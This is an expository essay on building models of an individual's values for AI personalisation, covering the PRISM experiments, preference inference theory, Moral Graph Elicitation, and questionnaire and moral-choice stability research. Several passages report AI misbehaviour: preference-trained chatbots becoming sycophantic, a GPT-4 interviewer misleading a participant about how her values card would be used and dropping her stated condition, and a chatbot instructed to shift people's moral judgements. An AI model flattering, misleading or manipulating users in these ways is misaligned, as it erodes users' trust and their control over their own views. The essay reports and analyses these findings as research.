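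The poor result for written descriptions is only weak evidence against guiding an AI by a readable model of a person. The chatbots that used these descriptions gave the shortest answers, which explains much of their low ratings, and the researchers used small models with prompts they had not optimised. The researchers expect the approach to work better with leading models. Richer descriptions had an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographic facts alone and 65 for the learned vectors.

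The same experiment shows why tests on simulated users can mislead. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant from that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four chatbots, it ranked them in the right overall order. But even when it read a participant's actual conversations, it named that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Perfect accuracy wasn't possible, because the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite just 68.8% of the time.

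Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI. Methods that rely on their explicit judgements, such as rating answers or stating preferences, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer things about them averaged 53. Psychological characteristics were among the least acceptable sources of information. These ratings favour learning from Dana's deliberate choices over profiling her personality without asking.

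### What people say they want

Personal vectors added little to pooled training, but PRISM participants did describe different wishes in their own words. Before rating any answers, all 1,500 wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, published in June 2026, sorts these statements by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, requested by 49% of participants, followed by warmth and friendly help (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

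Participants mean different things even by truthfulness. Some want verifiable facts, some want expert consensus, and others want all sides of a question or unpopular views. Participants also disagree about human-like behaviour. Of the 15% who mention it, 57% ask for it and 33% reject it. Among those who mention safety restrictions, 65% are in favour and 23% are against.

Many statements are also conditional. One participant wants no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and others distinguish between professional help and storytelling. The study goes too far in concluding that binary comparisons can't capture such distinctions. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it could learn that insults are fine when a user has asked for them, and a personal vector could account for the split over human-likeness. The practical obstacle is data, because twenty comparisons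 will cover very few of one person's exceptions.

The study also has limitations. The statements average 40 words and record what came to mind in 2023, so someone who left out a value didn't necessarily reject it. The question itself invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a statement expressed, with a chance-corrected score of 0.49.

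Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the statements they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Showing people their own words probably encourages them to agree.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal vectors bring such a small benefit, even though people's wishes vary so much, because most people share much of what they like in an answer. They also point out that a pooled model can pick up differences between people from their questions. If people who want blunt answers tend to ask certain questions, the model can learn to be blunt on those questions without any information about who is asking.

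Cases in which people's choices conflict with their stated wishes are more troubling for preference learning. In the June study's check of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 answers made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most errors. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. A reward model fitted perfectly to that user's choices would learn to avoid accurate answers about vaccines.

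PRISM-X reports a similar conflict on a larger scale. The chatbots trained on preferences were more sycophantic (they flattered and agreed too readily), and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after controlling for length. Participants may enjoy flattery and have chosen accordingly, or they may want honest answers and have mistaken flattery for quality, and either would lead to the same ratings.

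### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward, which captures what a person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. Write R for the reward, p for the planner and π for the behaviour. Then

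p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose a man eats cake whenever someone offers it to him. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | How he chooses | What an AI serving his reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Offer him cake |
| He is anti-rational and dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Keep cake away from him |
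| He has no wants | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |

The second and third explanations are absurd, but no observation of the man rules them out. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. In general, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward.

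An AI that acts on its guess about a person's reward function can do badly. Its regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever the AI does, at least one reward function compatible with everything it has seen would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the man's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The explanation "He has no wants and does what he does" adds only a few instructions, for a total of perhaps 1,010 bits.

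A sensible explanation has to include more. It might be that he loves cake, wants to lose weight and has less self-control when he is tired, and it has to specify how strong each of these is. That could take 1,300 bits. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation in which he hates cake, wants to gain weight and reliably acts against his own wishes. This fits his choices equally well and needs only about 10 more bits. Occam's razor therefore selects the empty explanation and hardly distinguishes the sensible one from its opposite.

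This argument falls short of a proof in two ways. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the result holds only for "reasonable" languages. Second, the claim that sensible explanations are longer than empty ones is a conjecture, which the paper supports by arguing that a sensible explanation must contain many details about human bias.

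### How much the theorem matters in practice

Few people would seriously consider that the man hates cake, and an AI may need only a few modest assumptions about human error to dismiss the idea too. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that, with minimal assumptions about what a person wants and how they act on it, enough data could settle the rest. They cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sightedness.

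Every reward model in this section already relies on such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry rule treats mistakes as random deviations from what people prefer, which excludes both the anti-rational cake-eater and the one with no wants. Variational preference learning gives each user a different reward but applies the same rule to all of them. The assumption is reasonable when someone compares two short answers about train times, but it fails for Dana at midnight, even if the reward is fitted to her alone. Nobody yet knows which assumption is right for sycophancy.

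Choosing the assumption also means judging what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and experiments in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which of two choices was rational. They therefore call the necessary assumptions normative.

None of this by itself gives value models an advantage. The theorem applies to anyone who infers what a person wants from what that person does, including friends, therapists and psychologists, and it covers speech as well as other behavior. If the man says that he loves cake, an observer can still suppose that he means the opposite. People understand each other because they share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An interviewer who writes down that Dana values her coursework assumes that she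 knows what she values and is willing to say so. That is more plausible than assuming that she wants whatever she watches at midnight, but it can be wrong if she is trying to impress the interviewer.

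## Asking people for their values in an interview

An interviewer has to take much of what people say on trust, but she can ask them why they choose as they do, which isn't possible when fitting a reward model to clicks. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues proposed in 2024, a chatbot conducts the interviews. It talks to each participant about a hard case and writes down a value in a fixed format. Other participants then judge which of the written values are wiser. The method is meant to produce one shared target for training an AI, but each interview concerns a single person, so it could also be used to model that person's values.

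### What goes on a values card

When asked for their values, people tend to reply with a single word such as "honesty", or with a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues want something more specific, so they define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. They call each thing the person looks for an attentional policy. The interviewer discards policies that are only means to an end and keeps those the person regards as part of living well. A value is a set of the remaining policies that the person often uses together in the same kind of choice, and a values card lists them under a title and a short summary.

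This format distinguishes people who mean different things by the same word. The paper shows three cards about honesty. Someone with the first card looks for doubts about her own evidence, someone with the second looks for phrases a listener could misread, and someone with the third notices whether her words feel true to herself. To help them be honest, an AI might check a source for the first person, reword a sentence for the second, and encourage the third to say something difficult.

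GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and GPT-4 asked follow-up questions. If she gave a rule, it could ask what good the rule protects. It could also ask about a time when she lived by a value, or about somebody she admires for it.

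One card from the parenting question is titled "Igniting Curiosity". Under this card, ChatGPT should awaken real interest within the user and help the user do the same for others. The things to attend to are moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to steer someone towards what they love. A parent guided by this card might ask what the boy is doing on the computer before deciding on a punishment.

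### Building a moral graph

In a moral graph, the cards are points, and an arrow from one card to another means participants judged the second wiser in a particular context. A person considers value B wiser than value A, in this sense, if she no longer needs A once she has learned to choose by B. This could be because B captures what really mattered about A, or because B balances A against other things that matter.

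Three cards from the parenting question are enough to show the procedure. They concern discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment.

1. GPT-4 looks for something good that two cards have in common. For discipline and curiosity, it names achievement and personal growth. It then writes a story about someone who moves from the first value to the second. The narrator sticks to strict routines and ends up exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy, happily reads about it for hours, and concludes that curiosity works better.
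2. Participants read the story and say whether the narrator became wiser. Suppose that 40 people vote, of whom 32 say yes, 3 say the narrator became less wise and 5 are unsure. The graph gains an arrow from discipline to curiosity, for the context "when motivation is an issue". According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same project, the organisers drop an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way.
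3. Participants do not consider either curiosity or a healthy family environment wiser than the other. Someone who moved between them would have decided that a different good matters, without learning anything about the first. The graph therefore has no arrow between them.

The missing arrow allows for a preferential gap like Nadia's, which a single reward would hide. But an AI still has to choose which card to use, so Klingefjord and colleagues score the cards with PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages.

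PageRank models a reader who follows arrows from card to card. In the usual version, the reader has a 15% chance at each step of jumping to a random card instead, and always jumps from a card with no outgoing arrows. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. If the graph contained only these three cards, curiosity would score 0.48 and discipline and family 0.26 each. Family would therefore rank below curiosity, although participants had declined to judge it less wise.

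### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After the team merged duplicates, the graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own card next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. About three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Two further samples of 300 people tried Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public vote on short statements that become written principles for an AI. The interview process got better ratings on every relevant question. Some of that may be because people enjoyed having a patient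 chatbot ask about their lives, which is little evidence that the resulting graph is better.

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that participants disagreed about the direction of only 2 of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes. However, GPT-4 had written each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. It could as easily have written about a woman who drifts from hobby to hobby until discipline lets her finish something. If voters who read that story also said she had become wiser, the arrow's direction would depend on how the story was told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

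The team mixed cards written for a participant's own question with cards written for the other two, and asked the participant which would be wise to apply. Participants picked cards from the other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). The team concludes that the cards generalise to new situations, but a card that fits questions about abortion advice, homework and rioters equally well may also be too vague to guide an answer to any of them.

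The team also wanted the graph to highlight the values of people with relevant experience. It found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank scores as more people voted but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one card on one question, and 78% of those conversations produced a different value.

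Nobody in the trial used an AI trained on the moral graph, so participants judged only the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model. The 2024 paper's evidence that cards can steer a chatbot is a sample conversation in which one of the researchers asks GPT-4 about a child who won't take his medication.

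### Thick models of value

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues made this method part of a larger proposal. They want structured representations of values for both AI systems and institutions, which they call "thick models of value". They contrast these models with preference orderings and with values written as unstructured text.

Edelman and colleagues object to preference orderings mostly on the familiar ground that a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. They also make an argument about how anyone learns preferences. A researcher could ask Dana to make infinitely many comparisons, but she will answer only a few. To find out whether she has integrity, the researcher might ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure or tell a friend an unkind truth. The researcher must already have some idea of what integrity is to know that these questions reveal it. They conclude that choosing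 which preferences to ask about requires a theory of value.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because variational preference learning chooses its own questions without any concept of integrity. But it can only choose from the comparisons that developers give it. If none of them sets honesty against kindness, the method will never learn which Dana would put first. Developers could draw a large pool of comparisons from real conversations and hope that it covers most of what people care about, but to check this they would need a list of those things.

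Edelman and colleagues' objections to text apply to written constitutions, the lists of principles that some developers use to train their models. One complaint is that anything can go on such a list. For example, a public consultation produced the principle that the AI should be fun, which gives a model little guidance. A slogan such as "Abolish the Police" may express loyalty to a political side or a considered view about community safety, and a reader cannot tell which from the words alone. Fixing the list can also have unpredictable effects. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model might start refusing to give any medical advice.

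They set three requirements for a better model:

- It should separate values from other influences on behaviour, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. It should also separate a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one that results from manipulation.
- It should represent values and norms that people share, such as trust within a community, and not only what each individual wants.
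- It should record the reasons behind a value, so that an AI can apply it in situations nobody had in mind when writing it down.

The proposal tries to meet these requirements by specifying the form of a value but not its content, much as grammar constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. Its main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation. The authors describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and say it is an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI as users would wish.

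A language model also has to interpret the values card. The instruction on one card from the trial is to attend to actions that align with the user's religious beliefs, which is about as open to interpretation as "be helpful". The honesty cards are much more precise. The card format encourages an interviewer to be specific but doesn't guarantee a specific card.

### Does the interviewer put words in people's mouths?

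Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, and it gives some grounds for worry. The participant began by saying an abortion would be murder. When asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have ended the pregnancy. She said she now thinks about how others would feel, and that the Bible guides her. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed to both in almost the chatbot's own words.

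The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, although she had spoken of neither. The card leaves out how others would feel, which she had said she pays attention to.

She approved the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, which was misleading because the trial was collecting values for one graph meant to serve everybody. When she repeated her condition, the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding it.

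Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied, and most said they felt well represented. But people can endorse statements they never made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When they went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

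Preference data has a similar weakness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if it were their choice. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, which suggests that many of the preferences were weak. But ordinary preference training records the choice before any swap could happen, while an interview depends on a person approving words that a chatbot wrote. The swapping experiments therefore challenge values cards more directly than they challenge preference data.

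A persuasive explanation can also change how people see themselves. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month, then used a language model to infer their values from the chats. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 in importance. The model rated it 2, explaining that he had never mentioned the subject. After reading this, he decided the model was right. We can't tell from his agreement whether he learned something about himself or gave in to a fluent argument.

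The risk is greater if somebody wants to influence the answers. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot had instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Among participants with low ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them, but the researchers report that this did not explain the effect. A neutral chatbot left ratings unchanged, but participants found the persuader no more convincing than the neutral one.

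GPT-4 had no instructions to persuade anyone in the moral graph trial, which makes it similar to the neutral chatbot in that respect. But the neutral chatbot avoided moral topics altogether, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-meant interview about morality can shift people's values.

One way to test the interviewer would be to count how many participants accept a card that came from somebody else. The trial did something close to this. When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead, and 95% felt that it represented them well. Many people may share the same values in detail, or the cards may be easy to agree with. Only a comparison with deliberately wrong cards could tell these explanations apart.

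### Who decides what counts as a value?

The chatbot interviewer is instructed to treat a rule as a sign of a deeper value. This helps with many people, since someone who says "talk to a religious leader" may care most about having wise mentors. But the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that some rules don't reflect a deeper value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else the person cares about. If a believer thinks that obeying God is the whole point, her card will probably be about something else.

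The team also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, and instructed it to treat strong moral judgements about other people's lives as a sign of ideology, so a campaigner against child labour would look ideological. But participants whose first answers were rated ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. The definition of a value is also written down, so people can dispute it. A reward fitted to clicks avoids the problem only because it counts everything, including Dana's two hours of scrolling.

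The definition also leaves gaps in a model of one person. If Dana said she cares about sleep only because it helps her study, the interviewer would discard it as a means to an end, even though she would still need it. Her tendency to get absorbed late at night, which is a trait, wouldn't appear on a card either.

### Does the graph still represent the individual?

The graph includes the card of the woman who wanted ChatGPT to follow the Bible, but participants preferred one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider a user's personal relationship with her faith and her own conscience. An AI trained on the winning cards would follow the preferred card even when talking to that woman.

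Klingefjord and colleagues write in an appendix that 89% of people whose card lost endorse the winning card ahead of their own. The section they cite for this figure reports only that 89% thought their card was in a fair position. People can think their card's position is fair and still prefer it to the winner.

To model one person's values, a developer could keep the interview and leave out the collective ranking. The definition of "wiser" refers to what one person would no longer need, so an assistant could show Dana a card that others consider wiser than hers and let her decide whether to adopt it. The researchers suggest separate personalised models only as one option for when the graph's arrows run in a circle and it cannot resolve a conflict.

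Dana would need many more cards than the trial collected from each person, and the interviews would have to be about her own life. Participants in the trial described how ChatGPT should advise a stranger. Someone who wants ChatGPT to encourage curiosity in another family's son may still insist on discipline at home.

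## Measuring a person's values with questionnaires

Dana could fill in a values questionnaire in less than ten minutes instead of doing a long series of interviews. Everyone responds to the same items, so researchers can compare her scores with other people's and see how much her scores change when she fills in the questionnaire again. The dominant theory behind such questionnaires is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

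### A circle of compatible and opposed values

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats values as broad goals and derives them from three requirements of human survival: people have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with each other, and keep their groups going. Since everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the same values.

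His original theory arranges ten values around a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single action can serve both, as when a weekend in an unfamiliar city offers novelty and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who leaves a steady job to travel, for example, gains stimulation but loses security. One main axis runs from openness to change to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

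Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare the circle to a colour wheel, on which each colour shades into the next. Researchers can divide the circle into as many values as they need, and the current version has 19. Schwartz and Cieciuch plotted these values using data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, placing values with higher correlations closer together. In the plot of the pooled data, all 19 were in the predicted order. Most individual groups' plots came close to that order, but those for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on one of the two dimensions.

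The circle describes which goals usually go together, but particular choices can be exceptions. Dana's coursework serves achievement and her videos serve hedonism. These values are neighbours on the circle, but at midnight she has to choose between them.

### From ratings to priorities

The latest full version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism or "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. Respondents rate how similar this person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The word "value" never appears. Schwartz assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else.

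People use such scales differently. Suppose Dana and her flatmate Priya rate four values, with one item each to keep the arithmetic short.

| Value | Dana's rating | Priya's rating | Dana's centred score | Priya's centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Achievement | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

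On the raw ratings, tradition matters as much to Dana as benevolence does to Priya. But both women put benevolence first and tradition last, by the same distances. Researchers bring this out by centring the scores, as GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends:

centred score = rating of the value − the person's average rating over all items

Schwartz prefers relative scores because values affect behaviour through trade-offs. When a friend calls while Dana is revising, her decision depends on how much she cares about friends compared with coursework, not on her general tendency to tick 5s and 6s.

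Centring also removes a person's average rating. Borg and Bardi point out that this average may carry information, for example about how she presents herself. Centred scores have to add up to zero, so raising the rating of one value lowers the scores of the others. If Dana comes to care much more about tradition and raises it from 4 to 6, her average rises to 5.5 and her centred score for benevolence falls from +1 to +0.5. An AI that tracked only these scores would conclude that her friends had become less important to her, though her rating for benevolence hasn't changed.

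Researchers can also ask people to choose between values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) showed participants 21 sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. These choices directly show a person's priorities, even if that person would rate nearly everything as important.

### How precise one person's score is

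Psychologists commonly report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the items for one value are consistent with each other. It roughly estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Schwartz and Cieciuch report an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 narrow values and 0.84 for the four broad ones. Humility had the lowest, at 0.47.

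An alpha of 0.70 is respectable for comparing groups, because noise averages out over many people, but it leaves a lot of doubt about an individual. Suppose Dana's score for hedonism is exactly average and scores follow a bell curve. With a reliability of 0.70, the 95% range for her true position runs from about the 14th percentile to the 86th. For a broad value with a reliability of 0.84, it runs from about the 22nd to the 78th. Three items are therefore far too few to support a flat statement in a value profile that Dana cares about pleasure as much as the average person.

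Shorter questionnaires measure values less well. The 21-item version that the European Social Survey used until recently has an average alpha of 0.57 for the ten original values, and researchers could distinguish only seven of the ten in its data. Its replacement has 20 items for 19 values, so most values are measured by a single answer. That is adequate for a survey of whole countries, but an assistant that relied on it would have very little information about any one user.

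### Stability over the years

Researchers usually measure stability by correlating people's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second.

Lake and colleagues measured the values of 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of 0.55 between the two measurements. For personality traits in much the same sample, it was 0.75. Traits therefore seem to be the steadier foundation for a model of a person, although part of the gap may come from the instruments. The personality test had four items for each narrow trait, while the values survey had one phrase for each value, which appeared in five different sets.

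Values were generally more stable when people considered them important. For wealth, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. At the 80th percentile, values were on average about as stable as traits (0.77 and 0.74). Benevolence and security were exceptions, perhaps because social norms support them regardless of what an individual thinks. Someone building a value model can therefore trust the values a person ranks highest much more than those they rank lowest.

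A correlation of 0.55 could mean that people's values change a lot or that the questionnaire is noisy. The 12-year panel in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* helps to separate the two. On average, people's values correlated at about 0.54 between surveys one year apart, about 0.53 between surveys three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If lasting change were the main reason for the low correlations, the three-year figure should be much lower than the one-year figure. Most of the instability must therefore come from noise or temporary swings. If these alone explain why the one-year figure is only 0.54, then people's underlying priorities still correlated at about 0.8 after 12 years (0.44 / 0.54).

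Two other studies fit this reading. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves for the four broad values, which average over more items and so contain less noise. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses German panels, correlations were about 0.50 when participants were young and generally rose as they approached fifty, from 0.46 to 0.72 for conservation.

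Some people change quickly. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, tested the new 20-item scale in interviews with 21 people in Germany, some of them refugees from Ukraine. Several asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. The team added the word "now" to the instructions, so the survey measures how people currently see themselves. An assistant helping a refugee plan her life would also benefit from knowing how she saw herself before the war.

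### Values and behaviour

How well values predict behaviour depends on the behaviour. Anat Bardi and Schwartz asked students about acts chosen to express particular values, such as observing traditional holidays. According to the summary in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, the correlations between values and behaviour exceeded 0.62 for tradition, hedonism and stimulation, and the link remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour. A correlation of 0.62 means that the value accounts for about 38% of the variation in behaviour between people.

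Values are less clearly linked to everyday behavior. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* correlated the 19 values with 209 everyday acts. Four values, including tradition and stimulation, had a clear pattern of associated acts. Six had a weak pattern, mostly of acts that people with that value avoid, and nine had none. Many everyday acts are compatible with almost any values. A person may cook at home out of thrift, concern for the climate or love of her family, so the act reveals little about her values.

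In earlier work that Lake and colleagues cite, the correlation between valuing tradition and acting on it also varied with importance, from 0.63 near the top of the importance scale to 0.22 near the bottom. Noise in the questionnaire weakens all such correlations too. Even if a value completely determined some behaviour, and researchers measured the behaviour perfectly, a scale with a reliability of 0.70 would show a correlation of only 0.84, the square root of 0.70.

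Even the strong correlations may be overstated. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values are more closely related to what people say they do than to what they actually do or what others report, because people want to appear consistent. A modest correlation with behaviour isn't in itself a defect for an AI meant to support Dana's values against her midnight habits, but it means her behaviour can't easily confirm that the questionnaire got her values right.

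### Admired values and different cultures

People like to say that good things are important to them. Schwartz's response scale therefore has four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity, so people can make finer distinctions at the end they use most. Centring then removes a person's general tendency to agree.

Neither step corrects for people's tendency to favour values that others admire. Across the 49 groups, the typical centred score was highest for benevolence, or caring about people close to oneself (+0.79), and lowest for power over others (−1.40). People may really have these priorities, or they may be reluctant to admit that they want power. If Dana marks benevolence up and power down to look good, centring leaves the distortion in place. Making her choose between the two wouldn't help either, since she knows which answer sounds better.

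Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare across cultures. Researchers distinguish three levels of comparability. At the first, the same items measure the same values everywhere. At the second, a given increase in how strongly people hold a value raises their ratings by the same amount everywhere. At the third, people who hold a value equally strongly give it the same rating wherever they live. Schwartz and Cieciuch found the first two levels for nearly all values, with some problems for achievement and power, and the third for none. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured all 19 values consistently in 9,590 people, but that doesn't justify comparing Chinese averages with, say, German ones.

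Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that the second level is enough to compare the order of people's priorities across cultures. This seems too lenient, because translation can change that order. If the Korean wording of the security items attracts lower ratings, every Korean respondent's security score falls relative to their other values, and centring doesn't correct it. An assistant that serves users in many languages could then wrongly conclude that Koreans care less about safety.

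### The same moral choice twice

Questionnaires measure values in general terms. Researchers can also test whether people have settled views by giving them the same hard choice more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed data from 52 participants, who saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them.

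The researchers define stability as the share of times a person gives her most common answer. Average stability was at least 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on three contested pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

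A changed answer can be noise or a change of mind, and the stability figure doesn't distinguish them. Suppose one participant chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while another alternates between them. Both are 50% stable. The first has probably changed her mind, and an AI acting for her should follow her later answers. The second's answers may be noise, or, like Nadia with her two jobs, she may have a settled view that neither option is better and pick one only because the experiment requires it.

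The evidence suggests a mixture of causes. Carelessness doesn't explain the contested pairs well, because Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were also least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests some real drift even within two weeks, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

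Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. This supports eliciting values, although Hall and colleagues' survey-swapping experiment showed that people can argue fluently for answers they never gave.

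### How predictable a person can be

Instability limits how well anybody can predict a person. Suppose Dana faces a set of two-way choices, and on each she gives her usual answer with probability p, independently each time. Two sittings agree when she gives the usual answer both times or the unusual one both times, so her test-retest consistency is

consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Someone who had memorised all her answers from the first sitting would therefore correctly predict 82% of her answers in the second.

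Researchers use this figure as a yardstick. Normalised accuracy is a model's accuracy in predicting a person divided by that person's own consistency. If a model predicts 72% of Dana's answers, its normalised accuracy is

0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The adjustment is fair in principle, since it would be unreasonable to fault a model for failing to predict answers that Dana herself doesn't repeat.

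A predictor's accuracy can exceed a person's consistency. A predictor that knew Dana's usual answer to every question would be right 90% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 110%. The true ceiling on accuracy depends on how her inconsistency is spread across the questions. If she were completely firm on 64% of them and answered the other 36% at random, her consistency would still be 82% (64% plus half of 36%), but no one could predict more than 82% of her answers. For two-way choices with this kind of random variation, a consistency of 82% means the ceiling can be anywhere from 82% to 90%.

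The time between sittings also matters. After an hour, Dana may remember what she said, which raises her consistency and makes the model look worse. After five years, she may have changed her mind about several things, which has the opposite effect.

A more serious problem arises when most people give the same answer. In one of the easy kidney pairs, participants chose the same patient 99% of the time, so a program that always predicts the popular choice would score 99% without any information about the individual. In one of the contested pairs, the same program would score only 53%, because that is how often participants chose the more popular patient.

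If a test contains equal numbers of questions like these two, the program's accuracy is 76%. Assuming answers vary independently between sittings, the stability figures that Boerstler and colleagues report imply consistencies of about 98% and 81% for the two pairs, or roughly 89% on average. The program's normalised accuracy is then 85%, almost as good as the 88% in Dana's example, even though the program makes no distinction between participants.

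Low consistency can inflate the ratio too. If Dana tossed a coin for every answer, her consistency would be 50%. A model that guessed would also be right half the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 100%.

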